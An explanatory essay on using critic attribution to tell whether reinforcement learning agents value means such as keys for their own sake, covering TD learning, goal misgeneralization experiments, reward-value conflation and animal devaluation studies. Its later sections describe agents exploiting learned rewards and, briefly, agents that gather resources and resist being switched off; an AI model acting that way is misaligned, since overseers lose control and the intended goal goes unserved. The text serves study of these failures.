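# Using critic attribution to detect instrumental values that have become intrinsic

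## What is a critic, and how does a means acquire value in it?

Critic attribution is a proposed method for finding out what a reinforcement learning agent has come to value. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents contain a critic, a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Attribution tools split a network's output into contributions from its inputs or internal features. Applied to a critic, they might show which parts of the situation raise the estimate.

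Critic attribution is of interest because critics, as a side effect of how they learn, give high scores to anything that regularly leads to reward, such as a key that opens a chest, a stock of fuel, or a position from which many moves remain open. Designers usually want this, since the score guides the agent toward later rewards. But the score can stay high after the connection to reward is gone, and the agent may then go after keys when there is nothing left to unlock.

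### Reward, return and value

At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward is a number, often zero, that comes from the environment or from a reward model (a separate network that scores the agent's behaviour). An episode is one run from start to finish, and a terminal state is one that ends the episode.

Because rewards often come late, the reward for a single step is a poor guide to what to do. Training aims at the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of the rewards from now on, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

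G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by getting the reward sooner. Murphy notes that discounting amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. Most of this section relies on the fact that the return from one state equals the reward for the present step plus γ times the return from the next state.

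A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a state, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy. Value therefore depends on the agent as well as on the world, so a key has no value to an agent that never walks over to a chest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. Reward is what the agent receives at a single step, so a state that gives no reward can still have a very high value if the agent can expect reward later.

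### The actor and the critic

In an actor-critic agent, the actor holds the policy and chooses actions, while the critic estimates the values of states. The best-known algorithm of this type is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes PPO as one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

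PPO repeats a short cycle. The actor plays for a fixed number of steps. For each step the algorithm then computes an advantage, a measure of how much better things went than the critic had estimated. The building block of the advantage is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state the agent left and s′ the state it reached. If the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state exceeds the estimate for the old one, δ is positive and the step was better than forecast. PPO adds up a fading series of these errors over the following steps. It then adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. A clipping rule keeps each round of changes small: in the setting that worked best for Schulman and colleagues, the actor gained nothing further once an action's probability had moved more than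 20 percent from its old value in the favoured direction. The critic learns in the same cycle, by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and a target computed from the rewards that came in.

The critic helps train the actor, but the finished agent chooses its actions without it. An engineer could delete the critic after training without changing the agent's behavior. This makes it harder to infer an agent's values from its critic. The critic's scores helped shape the actor's behavior, but the two can diverge. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, whose experiments supply the example below, found an agent whose actor and critic had learned to favor different things. The network's design also matters. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for the actor and critic in their simulated robotics tasks, but they also describe a version in which the two share parameters, so that both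 outputs depend partly on the same internal features.

### How the key gets its score

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard way to train a critic while the agent is still in the middle of an episode. After each step, it moves the estimate for the old state some way toward a better-informed figure, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

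The expression in parentheses is δ again. The learning rate α sets how much of this error each update corrects. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the rule corrects one estimate using another.

A small example shows how the rule gives value to a means. It simplifies Keys and Chests, a maze game used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), in which keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward. Suppose the agent starts in a corridor (state A), picks up a key (state K) and opens a chest, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Picking up the key earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, all value estimates start at 0, and a terminal state always has value 0.

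In the first episode, the agent walks from the corridor to the key. The reward is 0 and V(K) is still 0, so V(A) does not change. The agent then opens the chest. The error is 10 − 0, and half of it is added to the estimate, raising V(K) to 5. In the second episode, the step from corridor to key again gives a reward of 0, but the target for the corridor is now 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so V(A) moves halfway there, to 2.25. Opening the chest then raises V(K) to 7.5. The third episode raises V(A) to 4.5 and V(K) to 8.75.

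| After episode | V(K), holding the key | V(A), in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.90 |
| limit | 10 | 9 |

After n episodes, V(K) is 10(1 − 1/2ⁿ) and V(A) is 9(1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ). These approach the true values, which are 10 for K, one action away from a reward of 10, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for A, the state before it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes a closely related procedure, value iteration, in terms of ripples. A large reward raises the value of the states next to it, those states raise the value of their own neighbours, and after enough rounds even distant states have gained value.

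TD learning updates the corridor's estimate using only the key's score, not the reward from the chest. The update would be the same if the key had that score because it was valuable in itself. A method that waited for the end of the episode would have computed the corridor's actual return, 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moved V(A) halfway to it on the first run.

The critic's values also stand in for reward when the actor is trained. When the agent picks up the key in the second episode, the reward is 0 but the temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and an actor trained on that error becomes more likely to pick up keys. Late in training, with V(A) at 9, picking up the key produces no error because the critic already predicts it, while entering a dead end with value 0 produces an error of −9. Psychologists call this effect in animals and people conditioned reinforcement. The usual example is money,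 which works as a reward although its worth comes from what it can buy.

TD learning can also lower a score. Suppose training has brought V(K) to its limit of 10 and V(A) to its limit of 9, and someone then empties the chest. On the next run, the step from corridor to key leaves V(A) at 9 because V(K) is still 10 at that point. The agent then finds the chest empty, which cuts V(K) to 5. One run later, V(A) falls to 6.75 and V(K) to 2.5. The correction travels backward just as the value did, and it requires new episodes in which the agent tries the chest and gets nothing. If training has stopped, the critic's weights no longer change, so the old scores remain.

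### What the number leaves out

At the end of training, the key has a value of 10, but that number doesn't show that the value came from the chest. In a second world with no chest, where holding the key for one step gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, TD learning would produce exactly the same estimates after every episode, even though the key is a means to reward in the first world and the source of reward in the second.

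A table of two states has no internal workings to examine. The critics of modern agents are neural networks, and the way they work makes the problem worse but also makes it possible to investigate. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained received their mazes as images. A critic that takes images as input has no separate entry for each situation. It computes its estimate from the contents of the image, and it applies the same learned computation to images that never occurred in training.

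Several computations would fit the training data equally well. One critic might give a high estimate only when it detects both a key and a chest that the agent can still reach. Another might give a high estimate whenever it detects a key. The two critics give the same estimates in training if every key there comes with a chest to open, but they differ once a key appears with no chest to use it on. In philosophy, a thing has instrumental value if its worth comes only from what it leads to, and intrinsic (or terminal) value if it has worth apart from what it leads to. The first critic treats the key as instrumentally valuable. The second scores the key as though it were valuable in itself, but calling that value intrinsic would require more careful tests than this example provides.

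The key is also a proxy, a feature that correlated with reward in training but was not what the designers rewarded. Proxies need not be useful for anything. In Turner's example, the goal happens to be the only red object around, so training that favours reaching the goal favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Unlike redness, the key helps the agent get the reward, so the agent has good reason to seek it for as long as it needs that help.

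When a proxy takes over, the result may be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in situations unlike those of training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of ability, such as getting stuck in a corner of an unfamiliar maze. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal can navigate the maze perfectly and still arrive at the wrong place. They consider this potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only do harm by accident. They expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler to learn or denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. This seems to have happened with keys, since their agents went out of their way to collect more than they could use.

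Turner argues that an agent trained only on reward can end up wanting other things, and that this may seem odd because of the word "reward". In methods such as PPO, reward is a signal that adjusts the network, making some actions more likely in some situations. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent reward or aim at it. Similarly, a person who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to walk to the pizza shop again, and the thoughts that the experience strengthens are mostly about friends and food. Turner grants that some people do come to care about reward for its own sake and that an artificial agent might too. The essay is an argument rather than an experiment, but the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues support much of it. Their agents were trained with exactly the intended reward function and still learned to pursue something else.

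### The audit question

The critic gives the same estimate whether it scores the key because of the chest or regardless of it, but the computations behind the estimate differ. Attribution tools are meant to expose this difference by dividing the estimate among the critic's inputs. The chest should receive a share if the estimate depends on both the key and the reachable chest, and little or no share if it depends on the key alone.

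Whether an agent values something as a means or for itself hardly matters in a maze game. It matters more for things that are useful to almost any goal, such as money, computing power, access to other systems, or having many options open. An agent trained on a wide range of tasks would repeatedly find such things on the way to reward, so its critic could easily learn to score them highly regardless of the task. An agent that values resources for themselves has a reason to keep gathering them after the job is done, when an agent that values them only as a means would have no use for more. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to take them away or to switch it off. An overseer who only watches the two agents during training may see no difference between them, because gathering resources helps both earn reward there.

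## Do trained agents go on pursuing means that no longer pay?

In mazes, trained agents do keep pursuing means that no longer help them earn reward. The best-known case is Keys and Chests, the game used in the worked example above. Walking over a key adds it to an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. Walking into a chest while holding a key opens the chest, uses up one key and earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Then, with no further training, they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

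In the training mazes, keys are the bottleneck. Every key the agent finds can open a chest, so an agent that just hunts for keys does very well. In the test mazes, half the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest, whereas an agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have picked up only as many as there were chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display, with chests still unopened.

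Collecting surplus keys was a fairly minor mistake. It delayed the remaining chests, but with a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps takes only about 5 percent off the value of a chest. Chasing the inventory was a worse mistake because the agent lost the chest altogether. Langosco and colleagues described the behavior without counting surplus keys, so it is hard to say how often either mistake happened. They did report that the agent received much less reward in the key-rich mazes, but that gap also depends on how many chests the agent can open in each kind of maze. The evidence here is all behavioral, because the only critic they examined belonged to an agent trained on a different game, CoinRun.

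### Two readings of the surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But it might instead have learned a routine of collecting all the keys and then going to all the chests. That routine wastes little time when there are few keys, and an agent following it would pick up every surplus key in the test mazes even if it didn't value keys for their own sake. The routine could also explain why the agent chases the keys drawn in its inventory, because an agent that mistakes them for real keys would still have keys left to collect.

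Different mazes could separate the two interpretations. If a chest stands one step off the path between two keys and the agent already holds a key, an agent following the routine would walk past the chest, while an agent that valued both keys and chests would stop to open it. The experimenter could also move the last surplus key progressively farther away. An agent that places a definite value on a key should at some distance give up and go to the nearer chest, whereas one following the routine would pursue the key at any distance. It would also help to watch what the agent does once the keys run out, since an agent that cared only about keys would have no reason to hurry to the chests.

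### How rare the surplus has to be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game on a small grid and measured how much exposure to useless keys an agent needs before it stops overvaluing them. Their ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their key-rich levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They trained agents on different mixes of the two and tested every agent only on key-rich levels. With standard training, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10 percent of their training levels were key-rich.

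To check whether low scores on the test levels just reflected incompetence, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents by a proxy goal that rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests. The agents did well by that measure on the key-rich levels and earned plenty of real reward on the ordinary ones, so they had some competence. This is again evidence about behavior, and some key-collecting is sensible even for an agent whose only goal is opening chests. If two keys lie side by side, it is often quicker to take both before going to the first chest.

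So many key-rich levels are needed because training may not detect failures on rare levels. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 percent of levels are key-rich, an agent that fails completely on all the key-rich levels loses at most 0.01 of its average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well stop at such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this, which shows that an agent pursuing the proxy can count as nearly optimal, but not that training will produce one.

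They also tried training methods that select the levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. When they gave their most flexible method the exact best return for each level, agents kept pursuing the intended goal at every nonzero share of key-rich levels tested. When they instead estimated the best return from the highest achieved so far, the same method did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely get high returns on key-rich levels by chance, so the estimate was often too low to reveal the shortfall.

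*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports something similar in an agent built on a language model. The agent solved every task in which it needed a key to open a door, but it also picked up the key in 17 percent of runs where the key had no use. This evidence, too, is behavioral. The researchers conjecture that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games. If so, the habit would have a different origin from the maze agents', since the association need not come from any reward earned with a key.

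### Goals left over from earlier training

A means that has become an end would matter more if it survived further training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies something close to this. Its agents navigated mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on a single goal and 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more.

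Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had trained on, which makes 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. An agent's choices in such mazes could have been a jumble, since nothing in training had required it to choose between, say, a green ring and a black cross. To find out, they gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the choices as

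P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means the agent picks A about 88 percent of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions named the preferred object correctly in 89.73 percent of cases. That figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including many that trained with a distracting object in the maze, and it leaves out near-ties. Still, a list of 24 scores captures most of what an agent does across 276 pairs, so it seems fair to speak of these agents as having preferences.

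An agent's preferences reflected all of its training. One agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses. Afterward it still favored blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared those whose first goal had a given feature with agents whose training differed only in that feature. The first group valued the feature much more, even though the second stage had never rewarded it.

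Training on earlier goals also interfered with learning new ones. An agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already find the new goal by its color and had little need to learn the shape.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 percent of the clear cases, but in 77 percent when given only the last stage of training. Including the order of the stages improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so chance could explain any single result, but it is unlikely to explain the pattern across dozens of sequences.

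Brown and Young's agents still headed for blue diamonds after the diamonds stopped giving reward, which looks a lot like hoarding useless keys. But the blue diamond was the goal itself in the first stage, and reaching it was rewarded directly. The key was never rewarded, so its value had to propagate back from the chest. The agents therefore kept an old end, whereas the worry about keys is that a means turns into an end. The mazes in their experiment contained no means that could have become an end in this way.

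The 108 agents also had little chance to unlearn their old preference. The mazes in their second stage contained only the new goal, so no agent ever reached a blue diamond and got no reward. In the earlier example of the emptied chest, the key's score fell only because the agent kept trying the chest. Brown and Young found that a preference can survive a long stretch of training in which its object never appears. I would expect the same of a preference for keys, but the direct test would be to train agents first on locked chests, then on unlocked chests with keys still present, and see how long they keep making detours for keys. Their experiments, like the others so far, measured behavior and did not examine the critic.

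### When the reward itself pays for means

In the maze games, the reward was correct but the agents learned to pursue something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025; published in the AAAI 2026 proceedings) describes a second route, in which the reward function is at fault. Developers often train a reward model by showing people two short clips of behavior and asking which is better. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward, but people also consider what the behavior will lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike sweet food, or may hate vegetables and want to stay healthy. If a reward model treats every such choice as a sign of enjoyment, it will reward eating vegetables for its own sake.

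Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value, and they define its degree, β. Let r be the true reward for each state, r̂ the learned reward, and V* the value of each state under the best policy. Then r̂ conflates the two to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only stretch or shift the rewards, which makes no difference to which policy comes out best. What matters is the mixture on the right. A β of 0.05 means that the learned reward is 95 percent true reward and 5 percent anticipated reward, and at a β of 1 it consists of anticipated reward alone.

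A world with three states is enough to show the damage. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal, which is wanted for itself, gives a large reward M. In each state the agent can stay or move. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there a long time. From the instrumental goal it can move directly to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. Because the run never ends, Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, and V* counts future rewards relative to the best achievable average.

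Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01, with the values shifted so that the common state has value 0:

| State | True reward | Value V* | Learned reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The best policy is to keep moving. A round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Stopping forever at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Under the learned reward, however, a full round earns 103.85, or 1.02 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.90 per step. An agent trained on the learned reward will therefore stop at the instrumental goal and never reach the goal that made it valuable. With these numbers, a β just above 0.02 is enough to cause this.

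Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this to any minimum degree of conflation, however slight. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best for the learned reward earns a true average of −1. Theorem 2 explains how conflation can arise. It assumes that people compare single moves from the same state, that they judge each move by the value of the state it leads to, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others. With unlimited data, the standard method then learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. If people judge values correctly, this is complete conflation. With longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect a blend of reward and value.

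Theorem 1 covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of r and V*. They expect trouble wherever high rewards are hard to revisit and the agent can easily linger in a valuable but unrewarding state. Hand-written rewards can go wrong similarly. In a 1998 experiment they cite, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it.

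### Stuck at the top of the ladder

Marklund and colleagues take an example from a real game, Atari's Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get past a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They explain this as conflation: the top rung is valuable because the key is near, but the reward model gives reward for being there, so the agent can collect reward forever by staying. The agent needs the key to complete the level, but they say that completing it ends the game, and with it any further reward.

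The original experiment makes that explanation less certain. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the game score from their agents and trained them on a reward model. The failure appeared when they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. That reward model had apparently learned from simulated choices based on the actual game score, so no human was looking ahead. Ibarz and colleagues point to imprecise timing. Each clip lasted 25 steps, and a choice between clips doesn't show which moment in the better one earned the points. Some of the reward for the key can therefore end up on the moments just before it, so the agent is still rewarded for a means, but because of this imprecision rather than human foresight.

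Their experiments with human raters fit the foresight account better. The raters were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, yet in Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

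Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the reward predicted by a frozen reward model climbed during training while the game score collapsed. They found lasting failures of this kind only with frozen models. When labeling continued during training, raters, or the program standing in for them, could mark down the exploit once it became common.

A critic that scores a surplus key highly is wrong, because the key leads to no reward of any kind, but a critic that scores the ladder's top rung highly may be accurate about the reward it was trained on. In the three-state world, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects a learned return of about 390, which is what an accurate critic would estimate. The true return is −100. Comparing the critic's estimate with the learned reward would reveal no error, so an auditor would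 have to check the reward model itself.

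## What would show that a thing is valued for itself?

An agent that collects useless keys may value keys for themselves, or it may not have learned that they are useless. An experimenter can try to tell which is true by breaking the link between keys and reward and checking how much the agent still wants keys. Researchers have developed one version of this test in the theory of artificial agents and another in the study of animal learning. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent, because a trained network may keep a habit that further training would remove.

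### Cutting off the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time if it chooses right and 30 percent of the time if it chooses left.

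An ordinary causal diagram of this example has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If q drops to 0.1, the mouse switches to choosing left. If the ice gets worse and p drops to 0.25, the mouse also switches to choosing left, because that now makes it more likely to end up on the right.

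The decision rule therefore responds both to what determines the mouse's position and to what determines whether it gets the cheese. To find out which the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at a fixed rate wherever the mouse stands. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only because of the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to changes in where the cheese is.

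Kenton and colleagues record this difference by drawing a terminal edge, an arrow from the mechanism of a thing to the decision rule of an agent that values the thing for itself. The arrow has to meet two conditions:

- The decision rule still responds to changes in how the thing comes about after the experimenter has removed the thing's effects on everything downstream, and the agent is in a position to know this.
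- The response disappears if the agent's decision no longer has any effects. This excludes systems that change for reasons unrelated to what their actions bring about.

To test the key, the experimenter would remove the chests, let the agent learn that keys now open nothing, and then move the keys to a different part of the maze. If the agent changes its route to follow the keys, the key has a terminal edge. If its route no longer depends on where the keys are, the agent valued them only for the chests.

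The conclusion depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the thing an agent cares about, whatever leads directly to that thing will look like the goal. If a diagram of the mouse's world left out the cheese, the mouse would seem to value standing on the right. Similarly, if keys also opened doors and the experimenter removed only the chests, the agent would keep fetching keys to open doors, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it valued keys for themselves.

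Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but the proof assumes that the agent finds the best policy in every situation the experimenter creates. It also assumes that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. Separate training runs often produce different policies by chance, so an experimenter would have to repeat each run many times before drawing conclusions from a change of route.

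### A frozen policy does not adapt

Most of the agents in the maze experiments had stopped learning before testing. A policy with fixed weights is a fixed decision rule, so the rule cannot change in response to anything. Taken literally, the causal criterion implies that such an agent values nothing.

Kenton and colleagues accept this. They compare such a policy to a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat will keep switching the heater at the wrong times, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The thermostat together with its design process therefore counts as an agent, though the thermostat alone does not. Likewise, they count a reinforcement learning system's training process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces.

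This criterion has an awkward consequence for the surplus keys. Suppose the agent is retrained from scratch, with the correct reward, in mazes without chests. The new agent earns nothing from keys and has no reason to pursue them, so by this criterion the key is only a means for the training process. Yet the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained collected keys it could not use, and it would be odd to say it has no attachment to keys because a different agent, trained in a different world, would have none. The criterion can be applied clearly to the training process, but an overseer usually wants to know about the network about to be deployed.

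One way around the problem is to drop the requirement that the policy adapt. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes or no answer. Their measure scores how much better one can predict a policy's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is. If it goes there 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always goes there, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. This works for frozen policies, but it does not by itself separate means from ends. An agent that fetches keys to open chests behaves much like an agent that just wants keys, so both goals would score well until the experimenter finds mazes where the two goals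 require different actions.

Another way is to change something that appears in a frozen network's input. The network's weights are fixed, but it receives a new image at every step, so if it has learned to take account of chests, it can act differently when there are none. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests trained networks this way. It counts an outcome as intended if the agent would no longer have a reason to act were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Someone who burns down their garage for the insurance intends to get the money, because they wouldn't light the fire if the money were coming regardless. Destroying the neighbor's car is a side effect, because they would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

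Ward and colleagues apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right of each level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it kept running to the right. Because guaranteeing the coin did not change what the agent did, Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not its intention, or at least not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Agents trained with the coin in varied places changed course, so getting the coin was their intention.

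Intention in this sense covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot fetching coffee. It intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off before the coffee is ready, because it would skip any of these steps that was already done. An agent that needs a key to open a chest intends to get the key, and so does an agent that wants keys for their own sake. Giving both agents a key can show that neither picks up keys by accident, but the experimenter has to make the key useless to tell the agents apart.

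One of Ward and colleagues' tests on the language model GPT-4 shows how such an intervention can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behavior changed once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a maze with its chests removed looks unlike any maze from training, so an agent might respond to the unfamiliar appearance rather than to the missing chests.

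### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists face the same problem with animals, which cannot explain why they press a lever. They usually use outcome devaluation, in which they train an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal still works for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early example by Adams and Dickinson from 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. One group then received the pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and came to eat fewer pellets. Another group received the pellets and the injections separately. In the final test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn from new pellets that pressing had become pointless. The rats with the aversion pressed less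 than the other group. They had never earned a sickening pellet with the lever, so they must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with being ill.

In experiments reviewed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005), moderately trained rats cut back on lever pressing after devaluation, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. Daw and colleagues explain this by two ways of evaluating an action. An animal can look ahead, working out step by step what the action leads to and how good the result would be. Or it can rely on a cached value, a single stored number for how much reward the action has brought in the past. An animal that looks ahead takes a spoiled reward into account at once. A cached value contains no information about which food it came from, so it stays high until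 new experience lowers it. Daw and colleagues use TD learning to model cached values, so the critic of a maze agent corresponds to habit in their account.

A rat may press an old lever out of habit, and collecting every key could also be a fixed routine, so neither behavior shows that the thing is valued. A stronger test is whether the animal will learn something new to get a thing that no longer brings its original reward. Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. They trained rats to expect flavored sugar pellets after a particular light or sound. They then injected half of the rats with lithium chloride right after the rats ate the pellets, until those rats refused them. The other half got the injections and the pellets on different days. The researchers then removed the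 food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One briefly turned on the signal for the pellets, and the other turned on a control signal. The rats worked more for the pellet signal, and this preference was about as strong in the rats that had come to refuse the pellets as in the others.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, had already found the same with sugar water. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, takes this as proof that the signal had become valuable in itself and was no longer a means of getting food. The evidence from Burke and colleagues is not strong enough to prove this. The overall preference for the pellet signal was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and with so few rats, a moderate effect of devaluation could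 have gone unnoticed. Still, if the signal matters to a rat only because it predicts a food, it is hard to explain why the rat learns a new action to turn on the signal when it refuses to eat that food.

A maze agent could face a similar test. Suppose a maze without chests contains a switch that gives the agent a key. If the critic assigns the maze a value of 0 before the agent presses the switch and 10 once it has a key, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the first press produces a temporal-difference error of 9. An actor in training would learn to press the switch, even though this earns no reward. If the critic takes the missing chests into account, the error is 0 and the actor learns nothing from the press.

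Some values survive devaluation only because the animal has had no chance to correct them. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They made some of the rats ill right after a single session with the sugar water and tested them the next day without it. Those rats performed the second action less than rats made ill six hours later, but performed the first action just as much. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after their illness also performed the first action less. The first action's value had been out of date, so its persistence did not show that the rats valued the action for itself.

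### Letting the agent relearn

The rats' second taste suggests another test for a critic, which is to continue training after the reward is gone and see where the value estimate settles. In the worked example, holding the key had a value of 10 because opening the chest gave a reward of 10. In a second world, the same step gives 4 for holding the key and 6 for opening the chest, so the value is also 10. Someone then empties the chest in both worlds. The agent still starts each run with the key, each run still ends after one step, and the learning rate is 0.5.

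| Runs since the chest was emptied | V(K) if only the chest paid | V(K) if holding the key pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| n | 10/2ⁿ | 4 + 6/2ⁿ |
| limit | 0 | 4 |

The leftover value from the chest halves with every run and disappears. The part that the environment pays for the key itself remains.

A single reading is not enough to tell the two worlds apart. At a learning rate of 0.3, a pure leftover would also fall from 10 to 7 on the first run, but it would then go to 4.9 and not 5.5. In an example without noise, three successive readings a, b and c determine the limit even if the learning rate is unknown, because the gap to the limit shrinks by the same factor each time:

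limit = (ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b)

Readings of 10, 7 and 5.5 give 6/1.5 = 4, while readings of 10, 7 and 4.9 give 0. With a neural network and varying rewards, the experimenter would have to wait until the estimate levels off.

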